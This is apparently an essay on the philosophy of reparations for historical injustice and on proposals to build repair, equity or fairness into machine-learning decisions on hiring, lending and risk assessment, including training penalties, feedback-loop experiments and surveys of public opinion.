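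In Boxill and Corlett's fuller version, the people freed from slavery had claims against the slaveholders and against the state and federal governments that had failed to protect them. Nobody honoured these claims, and the freed people did not abandon them by failing to collect, because laws and guns prevented them from doing so. Their descendants have therefore inherited the claims, as they would any other property.

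One doubt about whether descendants can inherit a right to reparations is that compensation, unlike property, makes up for a loss to a particular person. Some philosophers conclude that the right to it dies with her. That is more plausible for pain or lost liberty than for unpaid wages, which an employer can't keep just because a worker dies before payday. Another doubt is that the freed people might have spent their reparations and left nothing to their children. But a bank can't keep a dead customer's savings on the ground that he would have wasted them. This second doubt is stronger against claims for interest, because how much the sum slaveholders and governments owed in 1865 might have grown by now depends on what several generations would have done with it.

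In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defends a libertarian theory in which a person is entitled to what she owns if she acquired it justly or received it by a just transfer. The theory rules out taxing the rich simply to make society more equal, but a principle of rectification applies where people acquired or transferred property unjustly in the past. Because few societies have the records to apply this principle in detail, Nozick suggests a rough rule of thumb, which is to organise society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible. He assumes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they otherwise would, and that people in the worst-off group are the most likely to be victims or their descendants.

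In the county, this rule would pay Ana and Ben. It would wrongly include Ben and miss Carla, so it would do no better than picking two people at random. It would do much better if nine in ten poor residents were descendants of victims and only one in ten of the well-off were. Nozick concedes that his example may be implausible and says each society must find the rule that best fits its own history. His argument gives someone who believes in repair a reason to act like a believer in equity, but only while the records, here the deeds to the farms, are missing.

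### Repair as a project for the future

In Iris Marion Young's theory, people can be responsible for an injustice without having committed it or inherited a duty from those who did. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney alone contracted with over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and the people who sewed the clothes generally received a small part of the retail price, often under 6%. Many of the small factories were close to bankruptcy, and buyers further up the supply chain pressed them to fill orders cheaply. Young doesn't excuse abusive factory owners, but she thinks blaming them alone leaves in place the system that produces these conditions.

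She calls this structural injustice. It exists when the combined effect of institutions puts large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power over them or access to abundant resources. It arises as people pursue their own goals within accepted rules. Everyone who takes part contributes to the process and therefore shares responsibility, even if nobody directed it or intended the result. They have a duty to work with others to change the process. This differs from the usual model of liability, under which a particular culprit is responsible for past actions.

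If the county's school funding kept both Ana's and Ben's families poor, Young's theory would give Carla and Dev a responsibility to help change it. Ana and Ben would benefit equally, and the farms would be irrelevant to the argument. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht, 2025) therefore separates structural repair, which an unjust structure requires regardless of its origin, from redress for a particular wrong. Lambrecht thinks justice requires both, partly because an apology has to come from whoever did the wrong. By the definitions used here, Young's theory is closer to equity than to repair.

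The Georgetown philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò tries to keep history in a forward-looking theory of reparations. He bases it on distributive justice, the question of who should have what, and calls this the "constructive view". A summary from the Munk School's *Reconsidering reparations* contrasts his approach with theories that aim at making amends or at restitution. (*Against Decolonisation* is by a different philosopher, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, without the middle initial.)

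Táíwò's book *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022) argues that slavery and colonialism built a worldwide system that still distributes advantages to some places and disadvantages to others. For Táíwò, reparation means rebuilding that system until everyone has what they need to relate to others as equals, including the means of survival, economic power and a say in politics. History determines who bears the burden of rebuilding, and Táíwò thinks more of it should fall on the racially advantaged, the Global North and institutions that hold plunder.

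In the review *Reconsidering Reparations, by Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò*, Blomfield asks whether defining reparations as building a just world makes them redundant. People would have a duty to build a just world even if nobody had ever owned a slave, and the world before colonialism wasn't just either. Blomfield suggests that the best answer is the theory's account of who should bear the costs. Without it, the theory would identify who should benefit but give no reason for Britain to pay more than an equally rich country with no colonial past.

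That answer requires a way to tell who owes what, and the theory is vague about this. Táíwò rejects asking how people would have fared without slavery and colonialism, because he thinks nobody can answer that. He proposes looking at how much the system has advantaged them. But Singapore, Ireland, Qatar and South Korea are all fairly wealthy, and Blomfield asks how much of that wealth comes from the colonial system and how much came in spite of it. That is hard to answer without the kind of comparison Táíwò rules out. Present wealth could serve as a stand-in, but then Carla would owe as much as Dev.

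Blomfield also notes that the Caribbean Community's reparations commission, one of Táíwò's inspirations, asks more specifically for European governments to make reparations to the descendants of their victims. Its first demand is an apology. A just world would benefit those descendants along with everyone else, but it would not by itself settle their claim against the governments that wronged their ancestors.

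### Descendants who would not exist without the wrong

Suppose that after losing their farm Ana's grandparents moved to a city, where her mother met her father. If the county had left the farm alone, Ana would never have been born. It seems to follow that the seizure did not make her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit developed the general version. Lambrecht sets out how it applies to old injustices, in steps that come to this:

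1. A person has a claim to redress for a wrong only if it injured her.
2. An event cannot have injured someone who would not have existed without it, if her life is worth living.
3. No one alive today would exist without the great historical injustices.
4. So those injustices injured no one alive today, and no one alive today has a claim to redress for them.

The third premise is probably true, at least for descendants. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so even a small change in her parents' lives would have produced somebody else, and the slave trade changed people's lives far more than that.

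The simplest reply is to deny the first premise and rely on inheritance. Ana can argue that the county owed her grandparents for a farm and that she is their heir, without claiming that the seizure made her worse off. Suppose a railway company owes a man damages for a crash, and he later marries a nurse he met in hospital after it. Their daughter would not exist without the crash, but if he dies before the company pays, she can still inherit his claim to the damages.

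Boxill and Corlett offer another reply for people who claim compensation for their own injuries. They imagine Tom and Beulah, whom the government releases from slavery but neither compensates nor treats as full citizens. Their daughter, Eulah, grows up in poverty and ignorance because the government goes on wronging her parents after she is conceived. If the government had started to treat her parents justly the day after her conception, Eulah would still have existed and would have had a better life. She can therefore claim for the harm that these later wrongs did her. Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, finds the same idea in Boxill and George Sher, who both argue that failing to make reparation is a further wrong. If the government never compensates Eulah, her children can make the same argument.

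Together these replies defeat the objection, but Eulah's argument has limits. Her claim is for what the government failed to do during her lifetime, which could be worth much more or much less than what it owed her parents. The argument also requires an institution that outlived the original wrong and kept refusing to pay, since a slaveholder who died before Eulah was conceived can't have wronged her parents afterwards.

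Any claim based on injury must also show that the past wrong caused the present harm. This is difficult because much has happened since 1865, and a government that had never allowed slavery might have kept Black Americans poor in some other way. Loosening the test for causation creates a worse problem, because it would hold wrongdoers responsible for remote effects. Lambrecht imagines a thief who takes a woman's bicycle, so that she has to ride the bus, catches a cold and gives it to a colleague, who then cancels a holiday at a resort. The theft contributed to the resort owner's lost income, but the thief doesn't owe the owner anything.

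Lambrecht proposes basing claims on the wrong itself, without requiring injury. In one version, Rahul Kumar argues that slavery marked all Black Americans as inferior, including those not yet born, and so wronged people alive today whether or not it harmed them. This argument can establish a claim without showing that slavery caused present harm, but deciding how much to pay still raises the question of causes. Kumar supports material compensation with the causal claim that years of inferior treatment produced large inequalities. Inheritance is still the firmer basis for a lender or government calculating a sum, at least where somebody kept records.

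In a variant of the problem, losing the farm may have pushed Carla's parents into the city and then into law school, leaving the family richer. *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* compares this to a case in which Alice deliberately shatters Betty's arm with a bat. Betty gives up sports, studies hard and becomes a successful doctor. Most people would say Alice still owes her compensation for the arm. If that is right, Carla's success does not cancel what the county owed her grandparents.

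### When circumstances change

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that changes over time can make an unjust situation just. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) imagines several groups living on a plain, each with its own waterhole and enough water for everyone. Out of greed, one group forces its way into another's waterhole and insists on sharing it, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole. The intruders would now die without the water, so justice requires the owners to share it. Waldron says that circumstances have superseded the injustice.

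Waldron developed the idea for New Zealand, where his own ancestors settled. A tribunal there found that the British Crown had acted unconscionably when it bought 34 million acres from the Ngai Tahu, a Māori tribe, for just over £14,750, about a tenth of an old penny per acre. The sale left the tribe with 35,000 acres. Waldron doesn't dispute that this was unjust. But the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and the settlers' descendants have nowhere else to go. He thinks people in that position have to share what is around them fairly, as if they were a new community.

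Critics say this rewards anyone who can hold on to stolen land for long enough. Waldron replies that an ongoing injustice should be stopped and reversed at once, even if it might become just later. Once circumstances have changed, he argues, deterring future thieves by withholding justice from the people who now need the land would be using one injustice to prevent another. This seems right when the people in need are the intruders' children, but it is harder to accept when the intruders themselves caused the change, as Waldron allows they may.

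The best reply to Waldron accepts his thesis but limits what follows from it. Caleb Harrison's *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* distinguishes restitution, which returns what was taken, from other forms of reparation. Changed circumstances can defeat a claim to get the land back, but that doesn't mean they defeat a claim to compensation. Boxill and Corlett argue similarly that even if the Māori are now only joint owners of New Zealand, they were once its sole owners, and the settlers injured them then. If Ana's grandparents' farm is now a housing estate, she may have no right to evict the two hundred families who live there, but she can still ask the county for money.

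This reply succeeds, and Waldron leaves room for it. He calls compensation for the original wrong a separate question and says that apologies, and "at least symbolic compensation", may be due to descendants, so the remaining disagreement is about how much is due. His thesis does count against proposals to restore nineteenth-century titles as though nothing had changed. But it shows only that an injustice can be superseded, and Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, doubts that the colonisation of Australia clearly meets the conditions. It is also unclear how population growth could supersede a denial of self-government. Lambrecht cites Douglas Sanderson's argument that colonial governments violated Indigenous peoples' right to develop their own political institutions and are still doing so, which would mean that much of the wrong is ongoing.

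### Why people who did no wrong should pay

Dev never took anyone's farm, and he may object to paying for one. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* (2019) strengthens the objection by changing the bicycle case so that Harry paid Dick $20 for the bicycle. If Harry has to return it, he loses $20 though he did nothing wrong. One answer is that Harry should return the bicycle and Dick should refund the $20, because Dick had no right to sell it. That works if someone can find Dick and he has $20. If Dick has died penniless, either Harry or Tom's heir must bear the loss, and both are innocent, so Harry's innocence can't settle the matter by itself.

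Boxill and Corlett borrow an answer from John Locke, who argued in 1689 that the victim of an unjust war could take reparations from the property of those who had waged it. Their children would inherit less, but they would not be paying for their fathers' crime, because that part of the estate was never theirs to inherit. This argument is hard to apply to slavery because, as Boxill and Corlett admit, it seems hopeless to prove which of today's fortunes came from slaveholders. They therefore argue that most white Americans consented to slavery by failing to dissent, so the enslaved had a claim on nearly everything white Americans passed on, including opportunities that later immigrants competed for. This is a lot to infer from silence, particularly in the Deep South, where, as they acknowledge, people could suffer for speaking out.

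A stronger reply is that the debtor is often an institution. Taxpayers routinely pay interest on bonds their government sold before they were born, and nobody blames them for the borrowing. The county that took the farms in 1955 still exists, and Dev pays as a taxpayer, which implies no guilt. Corlett makes this argument about the United States government, following Joel Feinberg's point that a group can be responsible for compensating a harm without being guilty of causing it. The reply works for governments, companies and churches that did wrong and still exist, but it does not show that a private person owes money because of who his great-grandfather was.

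It also doesn't settle how to divide the cost. Boxill and Corlett suggest that Congress might pass a tax of about 3% on every income in the United States, with no end date. At that rate Dev would pay $3,600 a year and Ben, who is poor and had no part in the wrong, would pay $600. Ana would also pay $600 a year, towards her own reparations. A government could avoid this by taxing only higher incomes. Locke's own theory supports that approach, because he held that when there isn't enough for everyone, a creditor who has plenty must give way to people who would die without the money.

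## The argument for repair instead of fairness in machine learning

Philosophers of reparation mostly write about what governments owe to the heirs of people they wronged. Davis and colleagues, two sociologists and a computer scientist, apply reparation to software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. They argue that fairness research relies on mistaken assumptions about society, and that developers should aim for repair instead. One can accept much of this criticism and still doubt that repair is the right aim.

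### Algorithmic idealism

Davis and colleagues use the term "algorithmic idealism" for building systems as though society were a meritocracy, where people's positions mostly reflect their talent and effort. In such a society, gaps between groups would come from prejudiced people or faulty statistics, and developers could close them by correcting errors. But many gaps would remain after those errors were corrected. For example, the paper describes health insurance that costs Black men more and white women less because their rates of chronic illness differ. The rates may be accurate, but insurers treat a difference that oppression created as a fact about the two groups.

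The paper discusses three kinds of fairness method. Anti-classification forbids a model from using race, gender or proxies for them. Classification parity covers statistical parity and the rules that equalise error rates. The third kind is calibration.

Amazon tried anti-classification in 2014, when it built a tool to rank job applicants without considering their gender. The training data were ten years of the company's employment records. Most of the employees were men, so the model learned to rank men higher, and it marked applicants down for attending a women's college or joining a women's organisation. Amazon tried to fix this, but the model kept relying on other information that indicated gender, and the company eventually abandoned the tool.

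The case is good evidence against hiding gender from a model, but much weaker evidence against fairness research, because parity and equal opportunity both require developers to know who belongs to which group. A simple comparison of how many men and women the tool recommended would have exposed the problem.

Davis and colleagues use COMPAS, the risk tool for American defendants, to argue against the other two kinds of method. They say that heavy policing of poor Black neighbourhoods helps create the reoffending rates that the tool's maker relies on, and that prison leads to further offences. They also point out that equal error rates would not mean equal harm, because jailing a Black defendant adds to existing racial gaps in wealth, health and family stability. This seems right, and none of the standard measures would detect that difference in harm.

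The charge of assuming a meritocracy applies best to calibration and equal opportunity, since both treat repayment or reoffending as the proper basis for judging people. It applies poorly to statistical parity, because a bank that approves 45 people from each group, regardless of how many would repay, does little to reward merit. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, analysed 526 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that most had good aims but dealt only shallowly with harm to marginalised groups. This supports the complaint that researchers neglect such harm, but does not show that they believe society rewards merit.

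### Intersectionality

Davis and colleagues' proposed alternative draws on intersectionality, the view that race, gender, class and disability shape people's lives in combination. The idea began in law, as a response to rules that dealt with race and sex separately and so overlooked Black women.

Fairness tests that check race and gender separately can miss a disadvantage to Black women. For example, a hypothetical employer shortlists 150 of 300 white men, 70 of 100 white women, 70 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. The shortlisting rate is 55% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women alike. The employer therefore passes a parity test for race and another for gender, although it shortlists only 40% of Black women.

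Intersectionality is also a political project whose followers want to undo hierarchies as well as describe them. Davis and colleagues therefore want Amazon to do more than run finer parity tests. Under their proposal, the company's hiring model would make gender "a primary variable on which to optimize". It would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, adjust for race, age and disability, and perhaps lower scores for signs of stereotypical white masculinity. They argue that if Amazon could not make this work, it should not use machine learning to hire people.

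To keep Black men out of prison, they suggest that COMPAS should classify Black defendants as high-risk only at a higher score than other defendants, and that developers should correct for heavy policing. They also endorse refusing some systems outright, citing campaigns against police use of facial recognition that led companies and legislatures to suspend it.

People outside computer science would do much of the work. Archivists would help choose training data and decide what data should not be collected. Affected communities would help design the systems, and according to the paper, Data for Black Lives has been training former prisoners in data science for this purpose.

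Davis and colleagues argue for repair on the grounds that developers have "no neutral option". Any way of distributing jobs or loans will reduce inequality, increase it or leave it as it is. Machine learning tends to entrench the result, because its decisions look objective and people find them hard to inspect or reverse. The argument shows that developers can't disclaim responsibility for the foreseeable effects of their systems. But it gives them as much reason to help people whose disadvantage is nobody's fault as to help people who were wronged.

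### Reparation without a culprit

Courts normally order reparation only when they can identify a wrongdoer, a victim and a link between them. Davis and colleagues drop this requirement because oppression works through institutions, language and habits, and can seldom be traced to one culprit. Some theorists, including Iris Marion Young, doubt that reparation suits structural injustice. Davis and colleagues agree that the fit is poor, and conclude that the legal idea of reparation is too narrow.

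This brings their proposal close to equity. They say they want to distribute resources according to "differential need", with history explaining why some groups need more. Suppose Amazon unjustly rejected a woman in 2012. She has the clearest claim to repair, but raising the scores of women who apply today would not help her if she now works elsewhere. It could help a recent graduate whom Amazon has never wronged.

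A defender could answer with Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò's theory, in which reparation means building a just world and history determines who should bear the burden. Amazon would then owe something to today's applicants because it helped to create an industry dominated by men. This makes the proposal more coherent, but its defender must then decide how much each institution owes, a difficulty Blomfield raised for Táíwò.

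Reparation also usually involves admitting the wrong. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), which applies the idea to making datasets, describes reparations as acknowledging past injustice and renewing trust. An adjustment hidden in a hiring model would do neither, since the applicants it helped would not know about it. Amazon would have to announce the adjustment and explain its purpose.

In *The Injustice of Fairness*, published in June 2026, Davis and Williams extend their critique from fair machine learning to algorithmic ethics in general, in fields from law and housing to dating. They treat algorithms as "entry points and levers" for wider social change. In her endorsement of the book, the media scholar Wendy Chun praises them for rethinking employment discrimination law and for analysing the obstacles to algorithmic reparation. The original paper only listed such obstacles, including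 political backlash, laws against using race or gender in decisions, and universities that reward researchers for staying within their discipline.

The publisher's summary of the book overstates the case when it says that fairness "perpetually fails". Comparing a system's performance across groups is a standard fairness method, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which the original paper itself praises, used it to audit facial recognition by race and gender. Those audits led several companies to improve their accuracy for dark-skinned women.

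### Looking beyond a single decision

Binns had already argued that judgements of fairness should take account of why base rates differ. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, builds a method around the same concern. Formal equality treats a decision as a contest and requires that everyone face the same standard at that moment. Substantive equality concerns people's real conditions and chances, and in Green's version its goal is to end social hierarchies.

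Green imagines a risk tool that predicts perfectly which defendants will reoffend. It would meet the usual standards for error rates and calibration, yet courts that followed it would jail a larger share of Black defendants than of other defendants. He attributes Black defendants' higher risk to past and present discrimination, so he thinks the courts would be punishing Black communities for conditions that injustice created.

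He proposes two kinds of reform. The relational response reduces the gap before anyone makes a decision. For defendants, that could mean better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which reduce crime. The structural response makes an unfavourable decision less harmful. Several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending. Others give practical support to defendants judged high-risk.

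In lending, these reforms would ease the conflict between calibration and equal error rates in different ways. If better wages raised the number of would-be repayers in group A from 30 to 60, as in group B, a bank could satisfy both measures even with imperfect predictions. Good public housing would make getting a mortgage less important, though the measures would still conflict. Green calls both reforms an "escape" from the impossibility result, but that is literally true only if base rates become equal. Equalizing them could take decades, and the bank has to decide on current applications in the meantime.

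Green's approach also challenges Davis and colleagues. A higher risk threshold for Black defendants would leave in place the practice of jailing people for predicted crimes, and it might not even change who goes to jail. Green cites studies in which risk tools failed to increase releases as expected, largely because judges responded to the scores in punitive and racially biased ways. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, likewise thinks the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

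Where people intervene depends on what they think went wrong. *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems* (Johnson, 2023) describes exam-monitoring software at the University of Southern California that made more errors about students with darker skin. Mike Ananny, a communications scholar who helped investigate the software, identified several possible sources of the fault, including the training data, the assumption that every student had a quiet room, and the university's reliance on large classes with few staff. Changing the model's threshold would address only part of this, and Johnson makes the same criticism of the proposed Amazon model.

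### Levelling down

Fairness rules can also fail the people they are supposed to help. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making a better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group. A parity rule allows this because it requires equal rates without setting what the rate should be, so a bank could satisfy it by lending to everyone or to nobody.

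Take the bank that can predict repayment perfectly and lends to 30 people in group A and 60 in group B. It could reach parity in any of these ways:

| Loans in each group | Change for A | Change for B | Borrowers who default | Would-be repayers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 30 fewer | 0 | 30 |
| 45 | 15 more | 15 fewer | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 30 more | None | 30 | 0 |

Each option involves 30 mistakes, so the bank would choose between them on profit rather than accuracy. The lender that Hardt and colleagues modelled breaks even at an 18% chance of default, which means a default costs it between four and five times what a repaid loan earns. Such a lender would make 30 loans in each group. It could then report perfect parity, although group A had gained nothing and 30 people in group B had lost loans they would have repaid.

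The middle option is harder to classify. If the bank has money for only 90 loans, group A can get more loans only if group B gets fewer, and people can argue about whether that transfer is just. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that don't help anyone.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the system identifies 60 of every 100 Black patients who will develop the disease and 90 of every 100 white patients who will. Developers raise the first figure to 75 by treating more doubtful cases as high-risk, but going further would cause too many false alarms. They can then equalise the rates only by lowering the figure for white patients to 75, which would miss 15 more cancers per 100 without making any Black patient safer.

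This happens in practice because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness rule. Changing the decisions a model is least confident about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. So the most accurate way to close a gap is often to raise one group's results and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Developers can easily miss such losses because fairness reports often give only the gap between groups.

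Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If the minimum in the cancer example were 80%, developers would have to raise the rate for Black patients, perhaps by collecting better data, and would have no reason to lower it for white patients.

This is a strong argument against pursuing equality for its own sake, but it doesn't by itself support repair. The minimum would give the same protection to a group whose records are poor because it is small and to one whose records are poor because hospitals turned it away for decades. Someone who believes in repair would add that those hospitals, because they turned people away, should pay for the missing data and might owe those people something even after the system reached 80%.

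The argument also counts against Davis and colleagues' suggestion of lowering men's scores. If Amazon had ten vacancies, this would let more women into the top ten. But if it interviewed everyone who scored above 70, taking five points from a man with 72 would deny him an interview without improving any woman's chances.

### Who may decide on repair

An engineer convinced by the case for repair may still have no authority to act on it. Suppose the company behind COMPAS quietly raised the risk threshold for Black defendants. It would be deciding for a county what the county owed and to whom, and voters could not remove the people who made that decision.

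Davis and colleagues don't discuss this objection directly, but their claim that no option is neutral partly answers it. The existing threshold is also a political choice, and a private company may have made that choice too. So someone with proper authority should examine the threshold, but this doesn't give the engineer that authority. Similarly, an official who drafts tax tables inevitably affects how much poor people pay, but must still leave the rates to the legislature.

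Involving affected communities would help, but their members may disagree, and the burden may fall on people outside those communities. Davis and colleagues list democratic oversight among the issues still to be resolved, but don't say who would have the final word. Green wants the public to decide democratically how to reform a policy and whether to use an algorithm at all, with disadvantaged communities having a significant say.

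The objection is much weaker when an institution repairs its own wrong. If Amazon discriminated against women for ten years, it needs no public mandate to make amends, though it must do so within the law. A vendor is in a different position because it may sell the same model to a hundred employers, each with a different history.

### Whether fairness methods already do this

Fairness researchers could reply that they already have the tools for correction. Parity can give a disadvantaged group more loans than its repayment record would, and equal opportunity often requires different cut-offs for different groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) calls systems that aim to redress past and current harms "affirmative algorithms". It adds that people who don't see the surrounding system as unjust may regard such an algorithm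 as discrimination.

Davis and colleagues draw on work about affirmative action in criminal sentencing and say the technical means of reparation already exist. So their claim to stand in "direct opposition" to the logic of fair machine learning is about purpose more than technique. A bank could use the same code to lower the cut-off for group A by 20 points whether it wanted parity or repair. But a bank that wanted parity would remove the adjustment once approval rates were equal, whereas one that wanted repair would remove it once it had made up for the past harm, whether or not a gap remained. Davis and colleagues say that a reparative system should protect poor Black communities "over and above" others, which suggests going beyond parity, but they don't say how far.

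### How much guidance developers get

Developers would need to know how far to adjust scores, but the original paper does not specify how many points Amazon should add to a woman's score or when it should stop adding them. Intersectionality makes this harder. An employer that recognised three gender categories, five racial groups, three age bands and two categories of disability would have 90 combinations. With 1,000 applicants, each combination would average about 11 people, far too few to estimate a separate adjustment reliably.

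Davis and colleagues reply that they offer a foundation, and that others will have to build tools for particular settings. They mention a project, led by the paper's third author, to build software that audits decision systems and adjusts them to reduce inequality as much as possible. Such software could be useful, but if it measured only present inequality, it would serve equity rather than repair, which also requires information about past wrongs.

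Green concedes that his method gives no precise roadmap and considers this a strength, because the reforms that are politically achievable differ from place to place. That is reasonable advice for a campaigner choosing between reforms, but less helpful to a developer who has to enter a number. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) recalls that data scientists later accepted his criticism and then asked, "How do I do that?" In his new book, he responds with a workflow that runs from choosing a problem to retiring a tool, and he judges an algorithm by its effects in practice.

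His own projects show why a workflow may not be enough. He helped build a promising system for urban renewal in Memphis, but the city couldn't afford the investments it called for. He also worked on an algorithm to prevent shootings while police departments were using similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them.

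## Formulas for equity and their test on data

Developers who need a number can get one from statistical equity, the measure that Mehrabi and colleagues proposed in 2020. It takes each group's rate of favourable outcomes in past records, adds the group's rate in the model's new decisions, and requires the totals to be equal:

P(Y = 1 | G = A) + P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Y = 1 | G = B) + P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

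Y is the past outcome and Ŷ is the new decision. Suppose a bank used to approve 30% of applicants from group A and 60% from group B. For the past and new approval rates to add up to the same total in each group, the new rates must differ by 30 points in group A's favor. The bank could approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which would bring both totals to 90. Statistical parity would only require the new rates to be equal, for example 45% each.

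The formula sets the gap between the new rates but not their level. The bank could also approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B, or 30% of group A and nobody from group B. In the last case, group A would get loans at the same rate as before and group B would lose all of theirs, which is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise.

Mehrabi and colleagues derive the formula from a longer one that multiplies each rate by the group's share of the cases. They assume that each group makes up half of the past cases and half of the new ones, so the shares cancel out. The shorter formula makes more sense when groups differ in size, because the longer one would in effect require the same number of approvals for each group, even if one had nine times as many applicants.

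### Building the formula into training

A common measure of the errors that training reduces is cross-entropy loss, L, which grows when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. Mehrabi and colleagues add a penalty, F, for missing statistical equity:

total loss = β × F + (1 − β) × L

The weight β runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the model is trained only for accuracy, and a higher β allows more errors in exchange for a smaller penalty. F is the squared difference between the two groups' totals for approvals plus the same quantity for refusals. If the bank kept approving 30% of group A and 60% of group B, the past and new approval rates would total 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. The squared difference would be 0.36 for approvals and 0.36 for refusals, so F would be 0.72. New approval rates of 45% for both groups would reduce F to 0.18, and rates of 60% for A and 30% for B would reduce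 it to zero.

Because F is only a penalty, training may stop well short of statistical equity if going further would cost too much accuracy.

### Results on income and crime records

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the penalty on a small neural network with two layers and 256 hidden units, using two datasets that were already standard in fairness research. The task with the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task with the COMPAS dataset is to predict whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years. In both cases, the groups were men and women. The researchers repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data, with 80% for training, and compared the results with those of the same network trained with a parity penalty or with no penalty.

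They measured success by "fairness gain". This pools the past records with the new predictions, finds the gap between men and women in the pool, and counts how many percentage points smaller it is than under the model with no penalty. They also simulated a feedback loop. They divided the test cases into ten chunks, let the model predict the outcomes for one chunk, added those people to the training data as though the predictions had come true, and retrained the model. After nine rounds they measured the gap in the enlarged records. These are the averages for β = 0.5:

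| | No penalty | Parity | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: accuracy | 84.8% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| Adult: fairness gain (points) | 0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Adult: gap after nine rounds (19.9 points at the start) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| COMPAS: accuracy | 66.8% | 66.4% | 65.2% |
| COMPAS: fairness gain (points) | 0 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| COMPAS: gap after nine rounds (11.8 points at the start) | 13.2 | 11.4 | 9.4 |

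Compared with the parity penalty, the equity penalty roughly doubled the fairness gain but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on Adult and 1.2 points on COMPAS, where the accuracy difference could be due to chance. The comparison favours equity by design, because fairness gain counts past and new outcomes together, as the equity penalty does, while the parity penalty targets only new predictions. The gains were also small relative to the original gaps. Raising β to 0.9 increased them to only 3.8 points on Adult and about 6 on COMPAS, and reduced accuracy to 79.4% and 64.1%.

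The feedback loop is a problem, at least on COMPAS, where the model with no penalty widened the gap from 11.8 to 13.2 points. The correction is harder to interpret. When the model predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, the simulation adds her to the records as a high earner but doesn't change her salary, so the recorded gap can shrink while the pay gap stays the same. The experiment would be more informative with loan approvals, because an approval is itself a benefit, but neither dataset contains decisions of that kind.

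Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) ran longer loops in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, training chains of image classifiers in which each learned from labels assigned by its predecessor. Over 40 generations on pictures of coloured digits, accuracy dropped by 10–15% and the gaps between groups grew. They then simulated algorithmic reparation, which Davis and colleagues had proposed, by balancing each training batch as evenly as possible across every combination of group and label. A "reparation budget" limited how many extra samples the program could draw to balance a batch.

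The balanced batches narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets. They failed on the fourth, a set of faces from seven racial groups, because the program generating the images produced too few faces from six of them. On one of the digit datasets, the difference in approval rates kept shrinking, but the difference in error rates began to grow after about 15 generations. Wyllie and colleagues point out that error rates depend on labels that may be biased, and say they cannot claim equity or justice for a method that aims only at equal numbers. They are right, because equal numbers in a batch are a form of equality, and the method uses no information about who was wronged.

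Similar loops affect language models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes models repeatedly retrained on synthetic text, using a dataset of short biographies. Gaps between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of decline appeared, even while the models became better at predicting text, so a developer who monitored only overall performance would have missed the widening gaps.

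### What the public prefers

Mehrabi and colleagues also asked 150 online workers to choose between equity and equality in four situations:

| Situation | Equity option | Equality option | Chose equity | Chose equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pictures illustrating the ideas | Resources according to need | The same resources for all | 134 | 16 |
| $21,000 in loans for three students with different scholarships | What each still owes: $5,000, $6,000 and $10,000 | $7,000 each | 115 | 35 |
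| 100 subsidised houses, after years in which 80 of every 100 went to white families | 80 to people of colour, 20 to white families | 50 to each | 59 | 91 |
| Four college places for ten equally qualified applicants, half of them the first in their families to attend | Three for first-generation students, one for another applicant | Two for each group | 44 | 106 |

The housing question is the closest to statistical equity, because it reverses the past rates exactly, and 61% of the workers rejected it. The loan question concerns present need. The students had the same qualifications and the same $10,000 tuition, and nobody had wronged any of them. An equal split would have given two students more than they needed and left the third $3,000 short, while the equity option let all three pay their fees. But with houses and college places, giving more to one group means giving less to the other,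 which may explain why support dropped. The popularity of the picture is therefore weak evidence that people would accept the formula.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* reports larger and more careful experiments with 1,193 people in the United States. Half read about an algorithm that recommended job applicants for interviews, and half about one that recommended defendants for release on bail. Some participants read that the algorithm treated all groups alike. Others read that, among people with similar qualifications or records, it favoured either historically marginalised groups or historically privileged ones.

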